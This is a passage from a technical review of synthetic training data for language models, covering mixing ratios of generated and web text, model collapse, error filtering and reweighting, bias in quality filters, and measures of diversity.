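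An invented example shows how a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in the amount of training text needed. With $D$ in billions of tokens, web text has $B=1$, $\beta=0.3$ and a floor of 2.5, and a mixture has the same values except for a floor of 2.35. Web text reaches a loss of 2.75 after 100 billion tokens, nearly five times the 21 billion the mixture needs. To match the mixture's loss at later points, web text needs even more, and by a trillion tokens it has used almost fourteen times as many as the mixture needs for the same loss. The ratio grows because the curve is flatter there, so each further drop in loss takes more text.

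Kang and colleagues found a gap of this kind. One-third rewritten text mixed with two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times sooner when the data budget was large. The results for 1-billion-parameter models depended heavily on the type of generated text:

| Generated text | Used alone | One-third generated | Two-thirds generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia style | No clear gain over web text | Better than web text | About the same as one-third |
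| Questions and answers | No clear gain over web text | Better than web text | About the same as one-third |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Worse than web text |

Larger models seemed to do better with a smaller share of generated text. A mixture with two-thirds rewritten text did slightly better than one with one-third as the amount of data grew, but slightly worse as the model grew. Some of this evidence comes from extrapolating to models with 400 billion parameters, over a hundred times larger than any that Kang and colleagues trained.

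The fitted floors deserve even less weight. They are estimates for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, and they rank textbooks alone ahead of web text, whereas web text did better in the actual runs.

Vocabulary may explain part of the benefit of mixing. Tokens that were common in the test texts but rare in the training text, such as certain Danish and Turkish words, produced high losses, and no single training set covered them all. But the mixtures beat even Common Crawl, which had the widest vocabulary and matched the test texts most closely, presumably because their cleaner writing made up for a slightly narrower vocabulary.

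### Thirty per cent or seventy?

To find the best share of generated text, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 billion tokens. For text in the style of Wikipedia, the best share was consistently about 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs to about 30% in the largest. For generated textbooks, it was under 5% in small runs and somewhat higher in large ones.

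The figure of 30% is approximate, because the shares listed for this search are 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100%, with nothing between 20% and 50%. The closest mixtures in the main experiment were one-third generated, and with rewritten text those did about as well as mixtures that were two-thirds generated.

Niklaus and colleagues, who built the FinePhrase dataset, first checked whether their students needed web text at all. They compared generated text alone with an equal mixture of generated text and FineWeb-HQ:

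| Format | Generated text only | Half generated, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The mixture scored higher with every format, although its lead for mathematics problems is small enough to be chance. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to web text restoring everyday language skills. HellaSwag scores did rise, by 0.7 to 1.3 points, but with FAQs and tutorials, roughly half of the gain in the average came from SQuAD v2, which tests answering questions about a passage. For tutorials, the SQuAD v2 score rose from 33.88 to 45.49.

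They then varied the generated share while keeping the total at 21 billion tokens. SmolLM2 1.7B wrote the text, and the scores are averages over the four formats:

| Generated share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 16.7 |

Scores were highest between 60% and 80%. FAQs and tutorials levelled off at about 60%, while tables and mathematics problems did best at 70 to 80%. From 60% upwards, the averages differ by only 0.1 points, less than the variation between random seeds, so there is no single best ratio in that range.

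The first 10% of generated text produced the largest gain, about two-thirds of the total improvement over the 11.82 that FineWeb-HQ alone scored in the earlier comparison. That 10% is only about 2 billion tokens, rewritten from the same kind of page, so it probably does more to familiarise the student model with questions than to teach it new facts.

### Why the answers differ

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they used different measures. Kang and colleagues scored students on how well they predicted human writing, and each generated token in the mixture replaced a human one. Students that have practiced with questions do better on Niklaus and colleagues' tests, and a student could easily get better at answering questions while getting worse at predicting a novel. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that loss is not the final goal and that benchmark tests would have been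 useful to add.

The web text also differed. Unfiltered Common Crawl resembled the texts on which Kang and colleagues tested their students, so replacing it did some harm, whereas the educational pages of FineWeb-HQ had given weak results on their own, so replacing them did little. However, unfiltered pages are often badly written, so rewriting them should help more. The difference in web text could therefore have raised or lowered the best ratio.

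The generators and prompts also differed. A student can presumably train on more generated text before the repetition hurts if the text is as varied as SmolLM2's. Neither team varied the measure, the web text and the generator separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

The teams' results on model size also differ. Niklaus and colleagues repeated the comparison between FineWeb-HQ and an equal mixture of FineWeb-HQ and tables, using several random seeds and four sizes of student. The mixture scored 4.7 points higher at half a billion parameters and 5.2 points higher at 6.2 billion, so larger students benefited at least as much.

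A developer has reason to start near one-third generated text if the model is meant to predict ordinary prose, and can use a larger share if it is meant to answer questions. Small trial runs help in choosing the ratio, but the best ratio in a small run may not be the best at a larger scale. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the best share changed with scale for two of the three kinds of generated text.

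### Model collapse

The students in these experiments learned once from a fixed generator, whereas in model collapse each student generates training text for the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the models lose the rare content in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

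"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" identifies three sources of error. A finite sample leaves out part of the data it was drawn from. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Training may also fail to find the best available model.

Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose each model copies the word frequencies in its training text. If a rare word, like "petrol" in the earlier example, is missing from one generation's sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero. A lost word never returns, so after enough generations only one word is left.

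Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, the 125-million-parameter OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original articles, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, perplexity was only slightly worse.

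In one example, the prompt was about the architecture of church towers. The first model continued with muddled sentences about churches, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Generating the text with beam search probably made things worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from the model's probabilities, so it discards unlikely text in every round, in addition to whatever a finite sample would miss.

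### A bell curve that narrows

The normal distribution, or Gaussian, makes the process easy to calculate. It has two parameters, a mean and a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures its width. Each generation draws $n$ numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and throws the old one away. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean $\bar{x}$:

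$$\hat{\sigma}^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\bar{x})^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2]=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

The estimate is slightly too small on average because $\bar{x}$ lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. With 100 numbers, the expected variance shrinks by 1% in each generation. After $t$ generations it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

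so after 100 generations it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays constant across generations. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero in practically every run. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage increases and decreases don't cancel out. A variance that grows by 50% and then shrinks by 50% ends at 75% of its original value. The average stays constant because the variance becomes very large in a few runs while it shrinks in most.

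For 100 generations of 100 numbers each, the variance that remains is:

| Estimate of the variance | Average over many runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 100 | 37% | about 13% |
| Divide by 99 | 100% | about 36% |

An average can therefore hide a collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes the same point using 10,000 simulated runs for each number of generations. The curve's centre also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the true mean. With the corrected estimate, the typical drift after 100 generations is as large as the original standard deviation.

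*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before a Gaussian collapses grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million samples per generation, collapse would take on the order of a million generations. For words, the paper proves that a word occurring $\lambda$ times in the original text has a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$ of surviving $k$ generations. Over 100 generations, this lower bound is about 63% for a word that occurred 100 times and about 1% for a word that occurred once.

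Sampling error therefore acts slowly on common content and quickly on rare content. It seems unlikely to have turned text about church towers into text about jackrabbits in nine generations, so the damage to OPT-125m probably came mostly from imperfect training and beam search.

### Keeping the original data

The mathematical results of Shumailov and colleagues assume that each generation of models trains only on the output of the one before. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a misprint of this condition in the original paper. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers keep the old data and add the new.

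One study trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on the TinyStories dataset. In each round, the latest model generated a new dataset of the same size, and a fresh model was trained either on that dataset alone or on the original and all the generated data so far. When new data replaced old, loss on TinyStories text rose each round, and by the eighth round a model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell.

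An accumulating dataset is also larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only newly generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original stories evidently helped by more than making the dataset larger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data, whether or not a human wrote it.

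To explain the result, they used linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round's model produces the next round's data, with fresh noise added. Let $c$ be the error after the first round. The expected error after $t$ rounds is

$$\text{replace: } c\,t\qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } c\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right)\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

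When data accumulate, the new data in round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the set, so their noise moves the fitted line $1/i$ as far as it would if they replaced the older data, and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the first round's if data are replaced and about 1.6 times if they accumulate.

Even when the error has a limit, it can still grow by up to 64% in linear regression. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same experiment with a model that generates pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it. The later pictures still varied in major features such as gender but no longer showed details such as glasses, so rare content was disappearing even though the average error grew only slowly.

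### Which assumption matches practice?

Part of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require the error to grow without limit, some count any increase in error, and others refer to vanishing variance or the loss of rare content. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

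Schaeffer and colleagues argue that deleting all earlier data after every round is unrealistic. Developers have been adding data instead. The training sets for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. They conclude that developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic scenarios but should take the loss of rare content seriously. Two of the four authors also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their assessment is not independent. Still, their point about deletion is hard to dispute, since a developer with a copy of an old web crawl has no reason to delete it.

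Developers also collect new human text, so simple accumulation isn't quite realistic either. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a more realistic set-up, in which each round adds generated text and a fresh batch of human text, and the human share falls over time. Developers also can't always train on all their data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes earlier work in which each model trained on only a sample of the accumulated data, and the error still levelled off.

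The same paper also cites researchers who disagree, some arguing that accumulation only delays collapse and others that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) helps explain how theorists can reach opposite conclusions. It proves that, for models fitted by maximum likelihood, accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples per round must grow, but only very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and models collapse arbitrarily quickly, even though maximum likelihood would find the right answer given enough real data. These cases are artificial, and nobody has shown that large language models either resemble them or meet the standard assumptions.

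More recent reviews also treat collapse as conditional. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable with generated data alone and considers a high enough share of real data critical for stability. Shumailov and colleagues had also recommended preserving access to the original data, so the two camps disagree more about how great the danger is than about how to address it.

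*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that methods for preventing collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows the generator or has labels for the data. A company that generates its own training text can set the ratio of generated to human text because it knows which is which. But a company that scrapes the current web does not know how much of it a model wrote, so the share of generated text in its training data may be higher than it intended.

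### One round is not a chain

Training a small model once on a larger model's text is not the recursive process that Shumailov and colleagues studied. The student inherits the generator's omissions, but they don't compound, because no other model trains on the student's output. In the Gaussian example, a single round reduces the expected variance by 1%. Results after one round, good or bad, can't show whether a chain of models would collapse.

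Some researchers nevertheless use the term "model collapse" even for a single round of training on generated text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, which could happen after one round. Kang and colleagues discuss *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), in which replacing as little as 1% of the training data with generated text could cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter model.

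Kang and colleagues' own results show that this doesn't hold for generated text in general. Models of up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on mixtures with rewritten text than on web text alone. Students trained on textbooks did worse, at least when the textbooks made up most of the data, which the researchers say fits the predictions of model collapse. A simpler explanation is that Mistral's textbooks were narrower and less accurate than the web. Kang and colleagues did not test what happens over several generations.

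A single round of training on generated text can now be part of a longer chain. Trinity Large's training data included trillions of generated tokens, so a student that trains on text from Trinity Large is already at least two steps removed from some of the human writing. Each step usually adds human text as well, which makes the process much more like accumulation than replacement. But the published experiments on long chains use small models, and none follows a series of large commercial models through several generations.

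## Errors in generated text and how they are filtered out

Mixing generated text with human text dilutes the generator's mistakes but leaves them in the training data. Developers therefore check generated text before training, or give less weight to the items they suspect. The right check depends on the kind of mistake:

| Error | Invented example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Text that does not fit its label | A glowing film review labelled "negative" | A second model that labels the text without seeing the first label |
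| False statement | An encyclopedia entry that puts Leiden in Belgium | Comparison with the source page or a reference work |
| Wrong solution | A worked problem in which 5 × 240 makes 1,020 | A program or a known answer |
| Answer that breaks off | A recipe that ends with "then add the" | A program that looks for a proper ending |
| Text off the topic | A weather report among film reviews | A second model |

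Some generated examples have the wrong label because the label usually comes first, and the generator doesn't always write text that matches it. For example, a generator asked for a negative review may write one that isn't negative. In *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 XL write film reviews to match given labels. A strong classifier agreed with the intended label on only 75.86% of them, compared with 96.22% of human reviews.

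Newer generators do better on simple labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) used Qwen3.8-27B to write short messages, such as support requests, each to fit a given answer. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test-set labels left after screening. Either model could be wrong when they disagree, so 3.5% is only a rough estimate of the remaining errors.

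More complicated answers still often contain errors. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) asked open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters for sentences with a grammatical analysis. Only 1.64% of the part-of-speech tags were outside the permitted list, but about 28% of the parses, which link each word to the word it depends on, needed repairs to form a valid tree. These figures understate the errors, because a permitted tag or a valid tree can still be wrong.

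Errors are harder to define when the task is subjective. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), three models sorted human-written sentences into factual statements, the writer's opinion and a mixture of the two. The models' labels matched the most common human label for 62.7% to 71.1% of the sentences. In *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026), human reviewers disagreed with 9 of 100 labels that a model gave to Reddit posts about peer support.

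The rate of false statements is harder to measure because someone has to check every claim. If the generator rewrote a web page, a checker can at least compare the rewrite with the original. Text written from a prompt alone has no source page, so the checker has to look the facts up elsewhere.

### How much do wrong labels hurt?

Khan and Misri measured this by deliberately changing labels in a training set of 2,818 messages. Their student was a 395-million-parameter model that picks an answer from a list. They tested it on 1,065 new messages with unchanged labels:

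| Training labels changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
| 20%, to the most easily confused answer | 79.4% |

Random errors spread the wrong labels for login questions across all the other topics, so no single wrong label becomes common. In the last row, every mislabelled login question was labelled as a password question, so the student could learn that mistake as a rule. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because each result with changed labels comes from one run, and Khan and Misri identified the easily confused labels from their models' behaviour on the test messages.

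Some of the generator's errors seem to be the more harmful kind, where one answer is easily confused with another. In 16 of the 33 multiple-choice messages where the second model disagreed with the label, it chose the easily confused answer. Khan and Misri estimate that a 3.5% error rate causes a loss of 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they are of this kind.

Having fewer examples did less damage than having many wrong ones. Training on half of the messages with their original labels gave 84.8%, better than training on the full set with 20% of the labels changed. A filter could therefore be worth using even if it threw away many good examples, provided it threw those away at random.

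### Checking before training

Generated text is easy to check when a program can test the result. Nadăs and colleagues describe running generated code to see whether it works. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can compare the final number with that answer. Both tests can miss errors, since code can pass its tests and fail on other inputs, and a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. If the generator also wrote the problem, there may be no known answer to compare against.

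A second model can check texts that a program can't. Khan and Misri's screening worked like this:

1. The generator wrote a message to fit a given answer.
2. A second pass saw only the message and the list of possible answers, and picked one.
3. The message stayed in the dataset only if the two answers matched.

This check can't catch a mistake that both passes make. Models also make mistakes when marking. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini marked solutions to three sets of mathematics problems and agreed with human markers on 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of the solutions. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that using language models to score or filter data introduces biases specific to the scoring model.

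Another method, which does not require a known answer, is to have the generator solve the same problem several times and keep the solution only if most of the answers agree. This filters out scattered mistakes well but works badly when the generator makes the same mistake every time. It also tends to remove difficult problems, because the answers vary most on those.

Having different models vote on a label makes shared mistakes less likely. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) used three models to correct the labels in existing datasets. It used the majority's answer, or one model's answer if all three disagreed. A person then reviewed a random sample of 500 inconsistent cases, partly to keep the models from changing the make-up of the data.

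### An invented example of a filter

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 items and 20% are wrong. A checker passes 95% of the right items and 30% of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Kept | 7,600 | 600 | 8,200 | 7.3% |
| Discarded | 400 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 77.8% |

The checker removes 70% of the wrong items, yet about one in fourteen of the items it keeps is still wrong.

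A second checker with the same pass rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would keep 7,220 correct items and 180 wrong ones, so 2.4% of the remaining items would be wrong. But if it made the same mistakes on wrong items, it would pass all 600 that the first checker missed. If it still rejected 5% of the correct items, the share of wrong items would rise slightly, to 7.7%. Checking twice with similar models can therefore discard correct items without removing any wrong ones.

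### Giving suspect examples less weight

Instead of deleting suspect examples, a developer can reduce their influence on training. SunGen, the method that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each example without any human labels:

1. Every example starts with a weight of 0.5.
2. A small classifier trains on the weighted examples.
3. The program measures the classifier's loss on a separate set of generated examples.
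4. It adjusts the weights in the direction that would reduce this loss, then returns to step 2.

The separate set also contains wrong labels, so step 3 needs a loss that they don't distort much. Ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, grows without limit as the probability $p_y$ of the given label approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate it. SunGen uses a loss proportional to $\ell=1-p_y$, which can't exceed a fixed maximum. Suppose there are $K$ possible labels, and a share $\eta$ of them are wrong and spread evenly over the alternatives. If $\ell$ is the loss on the true label, the expected loss on the noisy label is

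$$\left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)\ell+\eta$$

With two labels and 24% errors, the expected loss on the noisy labels is $0.52\,\ell+0.24$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the true labels. The errors shrink the differences in loss between classifiers, but the classifier with the lowest loss on the true labels still has the lowest loss on the noisy ones. This does not necessarily hold for consistent errors, such as the login and password mix-up.

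SunGen raised the average accuracy of a small classifier on eight tasks from 74.35% to 81.61%. A larger, pretrained classifier improved less, from 83.20% to 86.00%. On film reviews, 20,000 examples selected by weight gave better results than the full million without weights (79.96% against 78.29%).

SunGen's weights reflect more than whether a label is correct. Among the 10,000 film reviews with the lowest weights, fewer than 5% had the right label, according to the checking classifier. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, however, the student did better with SunGen's selection even though it contained more apparent errors than the unfiltered text. Gao and colleagues suggest that the most clearly correct examples were often redundant or too simple. Their checking classifier may also have misjudged some difficult examples. In experiments with AttrPrompt, a method for varying prompts, diversity also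 mattered more than label noise.

### Finding poor examples by watching the student learn

A student's progress during training can also help identify poor examples. Lago and colleagues recorded the probability $p_t$ that a model gave to an example's label at $T$ points in training, and calculated

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \text{variability}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\text{confidence})^2}$$

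Correctness is the share of those points at which the given label had the highest probability. In three invented examples with two possible labels, the measures are:

| Probability of the given label over time | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1 | Easy |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.5 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 | Hard |

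An example that stays hard throughout training may be mislabeled, or it may be correct but unusual, and the measures don't distinguish between the two cases.

Lago and colleagues used these measures to choose a third of each dataset and trained new students on it. They tested sentiment and emotion classification as well as the two grammar tasks. With generated text, the examples with the highest correctness tended to give the best and most consistent results, especially on test data from other sources. The hardest examples and those with the highest confidence generally did worse. High-confidence examples worked well with human text, however. The difference may arise because the generated examples a model finds easiest are also the most repetitive.

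The measures have to come from a suitable model. When Lago and colleagues changed the model they observed, most examples kept roughly the same position, but generated examples were more likely than human-written ones to be easy for one model and hard for another.

Selection also can't make up for a poor generator. With the full datasets, the best student trained on generated film reviews reached 44.1% accuracy on a five-way sentiment test, compared with 58.1% for one trained on human reviews. For parsing, the scores were 36.2 with generated data and 93.2 with human data.

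### Whose writing do filters discard?

A checker that passes 95% of correct text can still reject a much larger share of some kinds of writing than of others. Suppose that 500 of the 8,000 correct items in the invented example are in dialect or everyday speech, and the checker passes only 60% of them. If it still passes 95% of all correct items, it discards 200 of these and 200 of the other 7,500. Filtering then reduces the share of dialect and everyday speech among the correct items from 6.3% to 3.9%.

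Many quality filters are small classifiers trained to reproduce a large model's 0-to-5 scores for educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much these scores depend on style. They instructed a model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average scores from three such classifiers rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Between 5% and 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to one that passed a threshold of 3.

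The large models behind the classifiers may have the same problem. Human raters scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. Still, a developer who uses such a classifier to select generated text may be choosing it more for its tidy style than for its content.

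Filtering by quality score can remove useful text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) examined samples at different scores and found that some low-scoring documents had useful information but didn't present it as teaching. *propella-1* (2026) compared web text in six languages and concluded that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

The best evidence on how filters treat dialect concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automatic filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove this variety than the English associated with white Americans. African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps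 only educational pages.

Those percentages are rough because Deas and colleagues identified the dialect with a classifier built on Twitter posts. When native speakers checked a sample from another collection, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had flagged. Of the 16 filters, 11 were more likely to keep conversation transcripts than song lyrics or social media posts. But such transcripts are rare online, so this does little to preserve everyday speech in web collections.

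*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found a similar pattern for social class. The filter used for GPT-3's training data favoured writing from wealthy, urban and educated areas, although the study's statistical model explained only a small part of the variation in the filter's scores.

All these studies of whose writing gets filtered out looked at human text. A filter that scores only the wording would presumably treat generated dialect the same way, so asking a generator for more varied speech may achieve little if the filter then removes it. A developer can check for this by measuring the pass rate separately for each kind of writing.

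### Can a little human data help?

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human training examples with generated ones, keeping the total the same, in eight datasets for checking claims against a text or answering questions about one. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it sharply. In sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones reliably gave better results than using only generated text.

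They also estimated how many generated examples would help as much as 200 human ones. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the estimate was over 17,000. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the median estimate was only 237. These estimates come from fitted curves, and some extend far beyond the data, but the difference shows that the value of human examples depends heavily on the task.

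The benefit of human-written examples doesn't seem to come from variety alone, since the generated examples had about as few duplicates, and often fewer. The generated examples did stay closer than the human ones to the wording of the source text. The test questions were also written by people, so human training examples could have helped simply by resembling them. To check this, Ashok and May trained on some fact-checking datasets and tested on another, and more generated text still made the results worse.

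A small set of human-written examples can therefore supply something that removing errors does not. These experiments did not test whether it can also restore the dialects and everyday speech that filters discard. It could do so only if the examples included such writing and the developer did not put them through the same filter.

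## How alike generated texts are, and why

A dataset can be free of errors and still consist of a few texts repeated with different names and numbers. A developer with millions of texts can't read enough of them to judge this, so researchers calculate diversity scores, though the common ones don't always agree.

### Three measures of diversity

The simplest measure of diversity is vocabulary size, the number of distinct words in the dataset. Longer texts contain more distinct words, so a fair comparison has to correct for length. Vocabulary size also misses repetition when two texts make the same point in different words.

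Average pairwise similarity compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. For $n$ texts, the average is

$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

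The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different texts. Put the similarities in an $n\times n$ matrix, with ones on the diagonal, and divide it by $n$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ then add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are $(1+0.8)/2=0.9$ and $(1-0.8)/2=0.1$. The entropy is 0.325, so the two texts count as about 1.38 texts, which is their score. Two identical texts would score 1, and two unrelated texts would score 2.

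The Vendi score can separate datasets that have the same average similarity, as in this invented example:

| Four texts | Average similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Every text equally similar to every other | 0.33 | 3.46 |

Generated texts can become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning, so measuring only word variety can mislead. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, each of which answered every prompt 16 times. On story prompts, the version trained to reason before answering scored 0.80 on a length-corrected measure of word variety, against 0.23 for the untuned model. But its stories were much closer in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.80 against 0.46.

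### Fidelity and diversity

Generated text should be diverse, but it should also resemble the text it is meant to stand in for, a property called fidelity. Diversity scores don't measure fidelity, so a set of random sentences would score high. A single score for closeness to a reference dataset combines fidelity and diversity, so a low score could mean either that individual texts don't resemble the reference texts or that they are too similar to each other.

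Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, split such a score in two. In the simplest case, the generated and reference datasets have the same number of texts. Let $a$ be the average distance from each generated text to the nearest reference text. Let $b$ be the average distance when each generated text has to pair up with a different reference text, in the arrangement that keeps the total distance lowest. Then

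$$\text{fidelity}=e^{-a/\kappa},\qquad \text{diversity}=e^{-(b-a)/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average distance between two random draws from the reference dataset.

Suppose the reference dataset has one problem about recipes and one about trains, 10 units apart. Two random draws pick the same problem half the time, so $\kappa$ is 5. A generated dataset with two copies of the recipe problem has $a=0$ and $b=5$, so its fidelity is a perfect 1 and its diversity is 0.37. A generated dataset with one problem of each kind, each 1 unit from its counterpart, has a fidelity of 0.82 and a diversity of 1.

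Wang and colleagues then tested how diversity affects training, using GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with about 7,400 for training. They made seven datasets of similar size, using between 0.1% and 10% of the training problems as seeds. GPT-4.1 wrote variations on the seeds, and GPT-5.2 solved the variations. The number of variations per seed ranged from 999, when there were about seven seeds, to nine, when there were about 740. An eighth dataset, with one GPT-4.1 variation on every training problem, served as the reference, so that the model's style would not count as a difference.

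A 1-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned separately on each dataset and tested on GSM8K's test problems. Accuracy was strongly correlated with the diversity score (0.973). Its correlation with fidelity was −0.670, which could be chance with only seven datasets (p = 0.099). The model trained on the eighth dataset did better than one trained on the original human-written problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model gave the same result.

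Fidelity may still matter, because Wang and colleagues designed the datasets to have similar fidelity, so it varied too little to show much effect on accuracy. The close correlation between accuracy and diversity is also less surprising than it looks, since they deliberately varied only the number of seeds. But the experiment does show that training on hundreds of correct variations of one problem is a poor substitute for training on different problems.

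### Do different models write the same things?

Models also repeat themselves without a seed to imitate. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same answer: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

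Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a plot of the models' metaphors for time. The metaphors appeared to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

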